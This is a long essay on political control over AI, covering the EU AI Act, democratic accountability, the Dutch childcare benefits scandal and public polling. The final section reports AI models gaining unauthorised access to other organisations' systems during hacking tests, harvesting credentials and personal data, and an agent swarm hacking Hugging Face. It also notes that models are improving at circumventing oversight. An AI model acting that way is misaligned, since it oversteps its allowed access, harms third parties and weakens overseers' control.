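# Political control over AI and the meaning of "trustworthy AI" as a policy goal

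## Background: who builds AI, who regulates it, and where "trustworthy AI" came from

Political control over artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of public institutions to permit, direct, halt or reverse its development and use. Trustworthy AI, meaning AI that deserves trust, is a policy goal that the European Union (EU) has pursued since 2018, first through voluntary guidelines and then through a binding law. People often demand both together, as though building AI to a good enough specification would also put it under public control. To judge whether it would, readers need to know what the law counts as AI, how few firms build the most capable kind, who writes the rules in Europe, and why the EU chose the word "trustworthy".

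### AI systems, models and the firms behind them

Much of what is called AI is mundane. *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), the first AI strategy from the European Commission, the EU's executive, lists spam filters, machine translation and a Danish tool that helps emergency services recognise a cardiac arrest from the caller's voice. Article 3 of the AI Act, the EU's binding law on AI, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

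The key word there is "infers". A payroll program multiplies hours by wages because a programmer wrote that rule. A program trained on ten years of hiring decisions ranks new CVs using patterns it inferred from the data, and its owners may be unable to explain why it ranked one candidate above another. On its web page *AI Act*, the Commission cites this opacity as a reason for a special law. If nobody can find out why a system reached a result, it is hard to tell whether a job applicant or benefit claimant was unfairly disadvantaged.

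A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks competently, and developers can build it into many different products. Large language models are the most familiar kind. *AI Act* (2025), by the European Parliament's research service, gives OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral as examples. Most people need a system built around a model before they can use it, such as ChatGPT, which is built around a GPT model.

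EU law also distinguishes the firm that makes AI from the organisation that uses it. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has somebody else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether paid or free. A deployer uses an AI system for anything other than private, non-professional purposes. If a software firm builds a CV-ranking tool on an OpenAI language model and sells it to a supermarket chain, OpenAI is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the tool, and the supermarket chain is the deployer. A job applicant who never gets an interview is neither a provider nor a deployer. Article 3 of the AI Act uses the term "operator" for six kinds of actor, including providers, deployers, importers and distributors. It mentions "affected persons" in its definition of AI literacy but does not define the term.

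Very few firms are at the top of this chain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, uses a list of "notable" models kept by the research group Epoch AI. Of the 95 models on the list for 2025, industry produced 87 (91.6%) and universities working on their own produced one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11, for a total of 42. Epoch AI picks the models by hand for technical advances, historical importance or heavy citation, so the list does not cover every model, and the number of releases is only a loose guide to who has the strongest models. These limits matter little to the finding that industry dominates, because its share is so large.

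Most of the notable models also come from two countries, with American organisations making 50 and Chinese ones 30. Europe made two, one in France and one in the United Kingdom, which has left the EU. The EU is therefore writing detailed rules for a technology it mostly imports. Its leverage is the size of its market, since foreign firms have to follow the rules to sell there. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the model size, amount of training data or length of training for several of the most resource-intensive systems. Anyone who wants to check a developer's claims therefore depends on what the developer chooses to disclose or what a law can compel it to.

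### Guidelines, standards and laws

AI rules differ in whether they are legally binding. Ethics guidelines are advice, and companies are not fined for ignoring them. When the Commission presented the EU's guidelines in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), it stated that they were non-binding and created no new legal obligations. Companies must follow a law such as the AI Act, and authorities can penalise those that break it.

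Technical standards fall between the two. A standard is a detailed specification, for instance of how a company should manage the quality of its AI products, and companies can meet the law in other ways. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once such a standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a system built to it complies with the matching part of the AI Act. This gives companies a strong reason to follow the standard, even though it is formally voluntary.

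Human oversight shows how the layers fit together. It means that the people operating a system can monitor it, intervene in it or decide not to use it. The guidelines recommend it for AI in general, and the AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, meaning those with certain listed uses, such as hiring, or in regulated products. Lawmakers left it to standards to specify details such as exactly what operators must be able to see and do.

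Companies can also write and enforce their own rules, which is called self-regulation. In its 2018 strategy, the Commission gave self-regulation a modest role as a source of first benchmarks and said public authorities were responsible for ensuring that the rules respect fundamental rights. Regulators around the world have mostly kept to guidelines and recommendations, as the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, but the EU chose binding rules.

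Three institutions make those rules, and citizens have a different degree of control over each. The Commission drafts and proposes laws. National governments nominate its members and the European Parliament confirms them, so voters choose them only indirectly. Voters elect the Parliament directly. The Council of the EU consists of ministers from the national governments. Parliament and Council can both change a proposal, and both must agree to the same text before it becomes law. National parliaments receive the draft, as recorded in the opening of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act. They can object to the draft but do not vote on it.

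Parliament and Council can amend the laws the Commission proposes. According to the Parliament's research service, they added the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, arguably the part that bears most directly on the largest AI companies. The Commission also has a role after the Act takes effect. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems.

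### From a strategy to a statute

The EU became interested in trustworthy AI while it was also worried about falling behind. In its 2018 strategy, the Commission estimated that private investment in AI in 2016 was €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. It warned that without a larger effort the EU could end up consuming solutions developed elsewhere. The strategy aimed to strengthen European industry and spread the use of AI, to prepare workers and welfare systems for the change, and to provide an ethical and legal framework. For the framework, the Commission called for an "environment of trust and accountability" and promised draft ethics guidelines by the end of the year.

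In June 2018 the European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members, to write ethics guidelines and, separately, recommendations on policy and investment. Smuha, who coordinated the group, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that part of the motive was to help firms operating in the European single market, because governments and private organisations were already issuing so many ethical principles for AI that a firm could not tell which to follow. The group also wanted to avoid producing another list of principles that companies could sign and forget, an "empty PR-exercise" in Smuha's words, so it tried to turn principles into steps that developers could take.

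The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments on it, and presented the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. The Commission's page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. A checklist for organisations to assess themselves followed in July 2020.

By then the Commission was moving towards legislation. In February 2020 it published a discussion document, the *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, with plans for two "ecosystems". The "ecosystem of excellence" covered research, skills and investment. The "ecosystem of trust" was a future regulatory framework, aimed above all at high-risk AI. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to the Act's preamble, the Parliament adopted its position on 13 March 2024 and the Council adopted its decision on 21 May 2024.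 The law entered into force on 1 August 2024, with many of its obligations due to start later.

The EU changed its rules for high-risk AI systems before they took effect. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025. The Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (*AI Act*, 2026), and the Council adopted it on 29 June (*Voting result*, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case (*EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The amendment postpones the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were not ready, and bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

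### Protection and uptake

Throughout these eight years the Commission has wanted trustworthy AI for two reasons: to protect people from AI, and to get more of them to use it. In 2019 it warned that careless use of AI would lead to bad outcomes and to "reluctance by citizens to accept or use it", and it hoped that an ethical approach would give European AI companies a competitive advantage. In the White Paper it named promoting uptake and addressing risks as its "twin objective", and in the communication that accompanied the 2021 proposal it used the phrase "two-pronged policy". Both aims are now in Article 1 of the AI Act, which says the law's purpose is to improve the internal market and "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy.

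A government can reasonably want hospitals to use a good diagnostic tool and also want the tool to be safe. The Commission argues that regulation serves both aims, because people will not use AI they fear, and rules that make AI trustworthy will therefore increase its use. This reasoning conflates trustworthiness, which is a quality of the AI, with trust, which is people's attitude towards it. Uptake depends on trust, and people can trust a poor system or avoid a good one. Chatbots became widely used in 2023, before the AI Act was law, and probably few of their users were waiting for a regulator's approval.

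The two purposes can also conflict, as they did in 2026. In the Council's press release, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna presented the amendment as a step towards "a more competitive European Union" and cited the ban on sexual deepfakes as a sign that technical progress must respect fundamental values. White & Case told its business readers that they had gained time to comply. Rejected job applicants, however, must wait sixteen months longer for the rules on hiring tools, which were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The delay was also criticised by Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), who argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment gave Brussels more time without fixing this.

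Both purposes give people a passive role: the rules protect them, and companies and governments hope to win them as users. The Commission's 2018 strategy went further, saying that AI "is not just imposed on society" and that governments should steer the process together with employers, unions and civil society. But its aims were to share the benefits, equip people to use the technology and reflect on deeper social changes. They did not include deciding to do without AI somewhere. Anaïs Daly, an artist and researcher, describes the everyday version of the problem in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (2026): a person may be quite free to choose among the options on a screen but have very little influence over who puts them there.

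Suppose the provider of the CV tool has tested it for bias and documented how it works, and the supermarket chain has put a trained employee in charge who can overrule it. The tool might well pass a trustworthiness assessment. The applicants could vote for the Parliament that approved the AI Act, so they had a distant part in making the rules. But nobody asked them whether software should rank them at all, or by what measure, and they cannot stop it. Can an AI system satisfy a trustworthiness framework while the people it affects have no say over it?

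## What political control and democratic accountability mean

Political control over AI consists of four powers: to permit, direct, halt and reverse. A public institution can have some of these powers and lack others, which makes political control a more exact idea than "having a say". Applicants rejected by a CV-ranking tool have no say over it, but giving them one could mean anything from letting them vote every few years to letting them switch the software off.

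California's driverless taxis show how these powers differ. The state used its power to permit when it let the company Cruise test its cars on public roads. It could have directed the trial by limiting the cars to certain streets or hours. In the autumn of 2023 it halted the service. The philosopher Shannon Vallor told a US Senate committee that the state did so apparently because Cruise had concealed evidence about an accident in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian (*Testimony of Prof. Shannon Vallor*, 2023).

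Reversing a technology means undoing its effects as well as switching it off, and this is often the hardest of the four. *Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2024) gives an example from Kentucky, where officials withdrew an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud. Social work stayed automated, and social workers did not recover the skills they had lost.

### What political control is not

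Engineers have technical control when they can make a system do what they intend. Cruise's remote operators had to step in every few miles, so the company had some technical control over the cars it called driverless. The officials who suspended the service had political control over it, although they could not have steered the cars. Technical control can also exist without political control. A shop's pricing software may do exactly what its engineers want while no public body knows that it exists.

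The people who operate a system exercise human oversight over it. The supermarket employee in charge of the CV tool can put a rejected applicant back on the list, but cannot decide that the chain should stop using software to rank applicants. A city council can vote to issue parking fines automatically, with no official checking each one, and can later vote to stop. The council then has political control over a system that has no human oversight.

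Public ownership does not guarantee political control either. The Dutch tax office ran its own fraud-scoring system for years while politicians could not find out how it worked. Governments can also control products they do not own, for example by banning them.

Regulation is harder to separate from political control, because setting conditions is one way of directing a technology. A law might require an agency to approve every hiring tool that passes certain tests for accuracy and bias. The agency would influence how developers build the tools, but it could not reject one that passes, even if most people object to any ranking of applicants by software. Only the legislature could block such a tool, by changing the law. Political control can also exist without AI regulation, as when a minister cancels a government AI project.

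Political control over AI is democratic only if the people whom AI affects can authorise, influence and remove the institutions in charge. An autocrat who can close any laboratory overnight has a great deal of political control without being accountable in this way. Democratic institutions also need real power over the technology, since voters gain little from choosing a government that cannot affect it.

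### Political decisions in technical form

Parliaments make few of the decisions that shape an AI system. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck used the word "subpolitics" for politics that happens outside a country's representative institutions, for instance in laboratories, company boards and consumer boycotts. Bogiatzis-Gibbons applies it to the circles in which experts and interest groups settle how AI should work, including standards bodies, data scientists, academics, professional campaigners and the conference that published the paper.

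Suppose a committee of statisticians has to set the threshold at which a fraud detector flags a family for investigation. A lower threshold catches more fraudsters but also flags more innocent families. The statisticians can estimate how many more of each, but their training doesn't equip them to decide how many innocent families it is worth investigating to catch one fraudster. If they choose a number anyway, they are making a political decision, probably without anyone outside the committee noticing.

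In their introduction to Beck's *Risk Society* (1992), the sociologists Scott Lash and Brian Wynne argue that defining risk as the probability of physical harm gives technical experts "pole position" to set the agenda. Under that definition, someone who objects to having software judge them at all, however accurate it is, has trouble getting the objection onto the agenda.

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued that technologies can also be political in themselves, in two ways. First, a design can settle a dispute within a community, as in his example of a tomato-harvesting machine that favoured large farms over small ones. Second, a technology can require, or fit best with, a particular political order, as atomic bombs require a strict chain of command. Winner meant this to complement explanations based on social forces, and did not claim that machines alone determine politics.

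Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that AI is political in both senses. If a welfare office adopts an error-prone system whose decisions are hard to appeal, the system can further a policy of austerity without anyone voting for cuts. Training a large language model takes so much computing power that it suits a market with a few big firms. The welfare example is more convincing. Large models suit a concentrated market at today's costs, but cheaper computing or a tougher competition policy could change that.

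### Weak and strong democratic control

If technical choices can be political, how much of AI should voters control? Bogiatzis-Gibbons sets two thresholds. "Weak" democratic control covers only the AI that the state itself develops or uses. The label refers to how little it covers, because what it demands is considerable:

- Citizens must know that a system exists, what it is for and what it can do.
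- The government must use it under a valid law that voters can influence through fair elections.
- An authority independent of the executive must supervise it.

The transparency requirement goes beyond freedom-of-information law, since nobody can request documents about a system they have never heard of. Governments would have to disclose systems unprompted, for example in a public register. They could keep some details secret for privacy or national security, but not the existence of a system. The legal requirement means that a predictive system, unlike word-processing software, would need a law expressly allowing that kind of use, at least where the effects on people are serious. Finally, the supervisor should be able to restrict or stop a system as well as criticise it.

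Existing practice falls well short of this. Helsinki and Amsterdam publish registers of the AI they use, but Bogiatzis-Gibbons found that the registers lacked even basic figures on accuracy or fairness for many systems.

"Strong" democratic control extends to private companies' AI, in proportion to the power a system has over people's lives. It gives the people a system affects a binding say in the decision. It also covers whether to use AI at all in a field such as child protection. Weak control would cover a welfare office's fraud detector but not a supermarket's CV-screening tool, so the supermarket's job applicants need the strong version.

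Strong control would not have the public vote on every technical detail. Bogiatzis-Gibbons borrows five meanings of "control of technology" from the philosopher Carol Gould:

| Kind of control | What it decides |
|---|---|
| Technical | How to operate the system from moment to moment |
| Tactical | Who may use it, how and where, in a given workplace or office |
| Design | Formal constraints on development, such as accuracy measures |
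| Regulatory | Which uses to permit and which to prohibit |
| Production | What anyone may make in the first place |

The public would mostly exercise regulatory control, and would also exercise tactical control where a system has a large effect on a particular place. In an Amazon warehouse, for instance, national rules could limit how employers track workers, and worker representatives could supervise the tracking on site. Bogiatzis-Gibbons thinks production control is usually impractical because building many kinds of model takes little more than coding skills, a laptop and an internet connection. But a handful of companies make the most capable models, using enormous amounts of computing power, so a government could more easily decide whether anyone may build them.

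To control AI, ordinary people need to decide what a system is for and which harms are unacceptable, and they can hear competing experts first. They do not need to choose a training method. This is one reply to the objection that they will never understand AI well enough to control it. It is harder to settle who counts as affected. The group differs from system to system and changes over time, and states are unlikely to give foreigners a vote. Bogiatzis-Gibbons treats this as a tension that institutions have to keep managing and does not offer a solution.

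Others fear that such control would let majorities restrict what minorities may do. The blogger Andy Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and votes on whether its Muslim residents may build a mosque. The Muslim residents would probably lose. In Masley's view, a majority that dislikes chatbots has no more right to take them away from people who find them useful. He does want voters to have control where AI could spread dangerous weapons or concentrate power in a few companies.

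This is a good argument against letting a majority ban whatever it likes, and strong control needs limits that protect minorities. The argument is much weaker when an organisation uses AI on people who did not choose it. Someone who dislikes chatbots can mostly leave them alone, but a job applicant cannot avoid the tool an employer uses.

### Accountability

Accountability is narrower than control. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complains that the word has come to resemble a "dustbin filled with good intentions" and defines it precisely. An actor, such as a minister or an agency, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament or a court. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, either formal, like a fine, or informal, like a ruined reputation. Consequences need not follow every time, but if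 they are impossible, the actor is only providing information.

By this definition, a company that publishes a safety report on its new model is transparent but not yet accountable, because it may not have to answer questions about the report. A company that consults its users before a launch lets them participate, but it may never have to justify the result to them. A chief executive who must answer to shareholders is accountable, but to the company's owners rather than to the people its customers use the product on.

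Accountability is democratic when the forum represents the people whom the decision affects. In a parliamentary democracy, voters delegate power to members of parliament, who delegate much of it to ministers, who delegate much of it to civil servants. In turn, civil servants explain their actions to ministers, ministers to parliament, and members of parliament to voters at elections. Bovens's democratic test of any arrangement is how far it lets elected bodies monitor the executive and get it to change its behaviour. A court can also hold a government to account, and may protect people whom a majority neglects, but it acts on the basis of law and not as the voters' representative.

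Accountability also comes after the fact. A government might explain an AI system fully, accept parliament's judgement and dismiss the official responsible, all after the system had ruined people's lives. Democratic control therefore has to include a chance to refuse a system or change it beforehand. Five questions cover both stages, and they apply equally to a single AI system and to a body of rules such as the AI Act:

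1. Who decides whether and how to use the system?
2. Who authorised them to decide?
3. To whom must they explain themselves?
4. Who can overrule them?
5. What can an affected person do?

The formal right to overrule a decision does not guarantee control, because the body that holds it may lack the information or the will to use it, as happened in the Netherlands.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

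The Dutch state has paid parents a childcare allowance since 2005. In 2013, after the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had claimed other benefits using fake addresses, the tax office began to check more applications before paying. It selected them with a "risk classification model", a program that learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how people without it received higher risk scores. Officials then checked the selected applications by hand but could not see what had produced a score.

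The worst of the harm came from how the tax office then reclaimed allowances. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee's report, describes the office's methods. If officials found even a small error in a parent's records, they could cancel the allowance for the entire year and demand all of it back. If they suspected malice or gross negligence, they refused a personal repayment plan, and the parent had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments. Parents who could not pay might lose their car or home. The tax office also had a financial reason to be strict, because it had received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup that sum every year by reducing incorrect payments.

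Nobody knows exactly how many families this harmed. By June 2026 the government had compensated 44,000 people, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Sources told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of them had not been victims, which would leave at most 24,000 who had. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny this, but said it could not tell without reassessing every file. Some parents divorced or fell deep into debt, and the authorities took hundreds of children from their homes, as NL Times reported in *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024).

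How much the model contributed to the harm is also uncertain. The tax office stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents at childcare agencies it suspected of fraud, which did not require a self-learning model. Still, Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports that the odds of selection by the risk model were about eight times as high for people of foreign descent as for others in 2014, and almost six times as high in 2018. Differences in income or family circumstances might explain part of the gap. Removing the citizenship indicator would have made the model fairer, but the parents it selected would still have faced the same penalties.

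Responsibility was so scattered that no one accepted it. The finance ministry ran the allowance, while the ministry of social affairs was responsible for the policy. Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister who announced the tougher checks, told the committee under oath that he had not known officials were stopping allowances en masse before investigating individual parents. Bovens calls this "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a policy that outsiders cannot tell whom to hold responsible.

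Parliament had authorised much of the harshness. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on Dutch legislation, recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, arguing in effect that the benefits office had to apply the rules mechanically, and parliament passed the law without the clause. Politicians then spent years demanding a harder line on fraud. The policy was unjust even though elected institutions had permitted and directed it. The Dutch data protection authority later found, however, that the use of nationality was unlawful.

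Formally, the tax office had to explain itself to ministers, and ministers to parliament. But the committee found that parliament had repeatedly received incomplete, inaccurate or late information. According to Amnesty International, parents who asked which document was missing or which information was wrong often got no answer. For a long time, nobody outside the tax office, including politicians and oversight bodies, could learn much about the model.

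Several institutions could have overruled the tax office or pressed it to stop, but all of them acted late. The National Ombudsman reported on the treatment of 232 families in August 2017, four years after the crackdown began. Menno Snel, who became the junior minister in charge that October, regarded this as an isolated case until 2019. The Council of State, also the highest administrative court, allowed the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. The data protection authority published its findings on nationality in July 2020. Parliament's committee questioned ministers and officials in November 2020 and on 17 December declared that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice". The committee did not examine the risk profiles that used nationality, the most discriminatory part of the model, because they were outside its remit.

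The cabinet of Dutch Prime Minister Mark Rutte resigned in January 2021. By Bovens's definition this was a clear case of political accountability, since ministers had to explain themselves, parliament judged them and they lost office. But an election was already due that March, and Rutte's government later re-formed, as the AI Incident Database notes. In November 2021 the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* ("decision to impose a fine", 2021). The public in effect paid the fine, since the minister did not pay it personally.

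An affected parent could file an objection, go to court or complain to the Ombudsman. The tax office was very slow to handle objections, the courts mostly sided with it until 2019, and the Ombudsman could not order it to pay. Parents could also vote for the House of Representatives, which eventually investigated their treatment, but only if they were Dutch citizens. This excluded the people whose scores the model raised because they lacked citizenship.

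Early testing for discrimination, which trustworthiness frameworks recommend, might have exposed the citizenship indicator years before parliament acted. But only the legislature, the government or the courts could change the repayment rules. The resignation of the whole cabinet did not bring quick change elsewhere in government. In its annual report for 2023, the data protection authority warned that "very little has changed" in how public bodies use algorithms, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). The children whom the authorities took from their families are still waiting for an official apology, which the cabinet plans to make in January 2027, according to Nieuws.nl's *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari* (2026).

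## The argument that powerful AI must be under political control

Dutch parents lost their savings, and some lost their homes, to officials they had no way of stopping. The case for political control over AI starts from the view that nobody should have that kind of power over other people without answering to them, whether they work for a government or a company. It has four premises:

1. Power to set the terms of other people's lives, or to expose them to grave risk, is legitimate only if those people can authorise and check it.
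2. Those who build and deploy the most capable AI hold such power.
3. Markets, company ethics and technical safeguards do not let the people affected authorise and check it.
4. Political institutions can, at a tolerable cost.

If all four claims are true, powerful AI must be under political control. Vallor defended a version of each before the US Senate in 2023, though she was talking about many kinds of AI, not only the most capable.

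### Power that people cannot check

Vallor told the senators that free peoples may not justifiably live under powers that determine their basic liberties and opportunities but are in no way answerable to them. This does not apply to all AI, since a program that sorts holiday photographs affects nobody's liberty, and Vallor thinks it makes no sense to talk about governing AI as a whole. She thinks that, besides laws, professional standards, shared moral norms and market incentives also help make power answerable, though market incentives help less than some economists imagine.

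The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit has developed the idea behind this principle. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider the other's interests or opinions. The standard example is a slave with a kind master, who never beats the slave or gives an unwelcome order. Pettit thinks the slave is still unfree, because the master could change his mind tomorrow and the slave has to keep him in a good mood. Pettit therefore rejects the definition of freedom as being left alone, which would count the slave as free.

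If Pettit is right, a company can behave well and still hold illegitimate power. The supermarket's CV tool may be fair, and its managers may willingly correct any mistake an applicant points out. But if no law lets applicants insist on a correction, they depend on the managers' goodwill. People who think that only actual interference reduces freedom will see nothing wrong with this, and that difference explains much of the disagreement about private control of AI.

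The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick would have rejected the premise for another reason. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer will change all their lives, but that doesn't entitle the men to a vote, because the decision is hers. By the same reasoning, a company that has paid for its chips and engineers may build what it likes, and the people affected have no right to a say.

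Nozick's example of the woman and her suitors refutes the idea that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. If OpenAI withdrew a chatbot that millions of people were fond of, it would upset them, but it would not wrong them by failing to hold a vote. The premise about legitimate power is narrower than that idea. The woman has not put her suitors in danger, whereas a company that exposes strangers to a grave risk is risking more than its own property. Nozick recognized this difficulty in a chapter on risky activities, where he concluded that people may forbid some of them if they compensate those the ban disadvantages. Property rights therefore protect a lot of ordinary AI business from public interference, but they don't give anyone a right to endanger others.

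### How much power AI companies have

A handful of companies make the most capable models, and few others could afford to compete with them. Anthropic alone disclosed $750 billion in computing commitments in the prospectus for its initial public offering, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

More than 90 pages of Anthropic's prospectus are about risks. The company warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models were getting better at circumventing oversight and might work too fast for human reviewers to keep up. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to get administrator access, collected more login details, changed the system's settings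 and accessed personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

Companies going public commonly publish long lists of risks, as the IPO expert Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A warning can protect a company if investors later sue. Both points are reasons to discount the predictions in the prospectus, but they do not apply to the break-ins, which happened. The person whose information the model accessed had presumably not agreed to be part of a test.

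Madison Mills of Axios reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some of these anonymous sources think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

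Vallor supports the premise for different reasons. In 2023 she called many claims about human extinction "wildly exaggerated" and pointed to harm that automated decisions had already done, including false arrests, lost jobs and bankruptcies. So people can agree that AI gives some organisations great power over others without agreeing on whether it threatens humanity. But the two concerns involve different organisations. A few developers could cause a catastrophe, while the employer using the tool has most of the power over a job applicant's prospects. An applicant rejected by one supermarket chain can try another, but this will not help much if every chain has bought the same tool.

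In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI is so exceptional. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform economies. Researchers may discover a new method quickly, but companies have to build useful products with it, and customers have to reorganise their work before the products make much difference. Factory owners, for instance, had to redesign their factories to get the full benefit of electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep control of AI by familiar means, such as monitoring it and limiting what it can access. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict who may have powerful models, partly because such restrictions would concentrate power.

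AI has advanced very quickly since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote this. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproved for more than 150 years. This does not refute their view, because they never said that models would stay weak, and a proof changes nothing in a hospital, for example, until somebody finds a use for it. The recent failures of control are a bigger problem for their view. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The people who spoke to Mills also described the strongest unreleased models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

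Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that these were ordinary security failures with ordinary remedies. Even if they are right, AI companies may be powerful enough to need outside control. Aeroplanes and medicines are normal technologies, and governments regulate both closely because a careless manufacturer can kill people who could not check the product themselves. If AI is like them, governments have little reason to claim emergency powers over it but still have good reason to inspect it.

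### Promises, customers and courts

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a recent interview that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. He may be right about the trade-off, but Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected him to make it.

Anthropic sounds more cautious. A spokesperson told Mills that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Even if Anthropic keeps its word, it is like Pettit's kind master, since it alone decides when to hold back. It also has reasons not to. In its prospectus, it admitted that its success depends on having the best models and that their capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures.

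Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google's AI company DeepMind, spent two years helping Google set up an ethics board with nine independent members. The members would have had no legal power to block a technology and would have depended on what the company showed them. Google was also free to drop the board. Campaigners then objected to one member's remarks about gay and transgender people, several members left, and the project collapsed within a week. Suleyman tells the story in an interview quoted by Masley.

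Better technical safeguards would increase only the owner's control over a model, so they would not give the public a say either.

Most Americans say they want outside control of AI. Quinnipiac University polled adults in late September 2026 for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises a poll that the research centre AP-NORC ran the same week. Two polls from the summer, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), asked more directly about the government's role.

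| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 points | Should companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows AI development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 points | Is AI developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, ±4.2 points | Should the government or companies lead on safety standards? | 62% government, 24% companies |
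| Verasight | 1,690 adults, ±2.8 points | Should the federal government be able to block a risky system? | 80% support |

The wording of the questions affects the results. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. Under the "no regulation" option, users would be solely responsible for illegal activity, which probably deterred some people from choosing it. The institute also recruited from web panels that people choose to join, a weaker method than AP-NORC's probability sample. And 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, but the question mentioned no drawbacks, which made it easy to agree. Still, when the institute offered a government alternative, company-led standards and voluntary review each got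 less than a quarter of responses.

People are more divided about AI itself. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 35.6% agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create AI, given its potential benefits. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation found in 2025 that Americans were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals in Congress to regulate AI.

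Companies can legitimately make unpopular decisions, so public disagreement with AI companies' decisions does not prove that the companies lack legitimacy. But it would be hard to argue that the public has tacitly authorised them to decide on its behalf. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In the Verasight poll, 43% thought that regulations drafted by the industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

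Markets give people some influence. A customer who thinks OpenAI is reckless can switch to Anthropic, and a company with a bad reputation will lose business. This works well when the customer bears the risk. But a job applicant is not the supermarket's customer, and Hugging Face could not have avoided the hack by taking its business elsewhere. Competition can even increase the danger to outsiders, because the company that spends longest on safety tests may lose customers to a faster rival.

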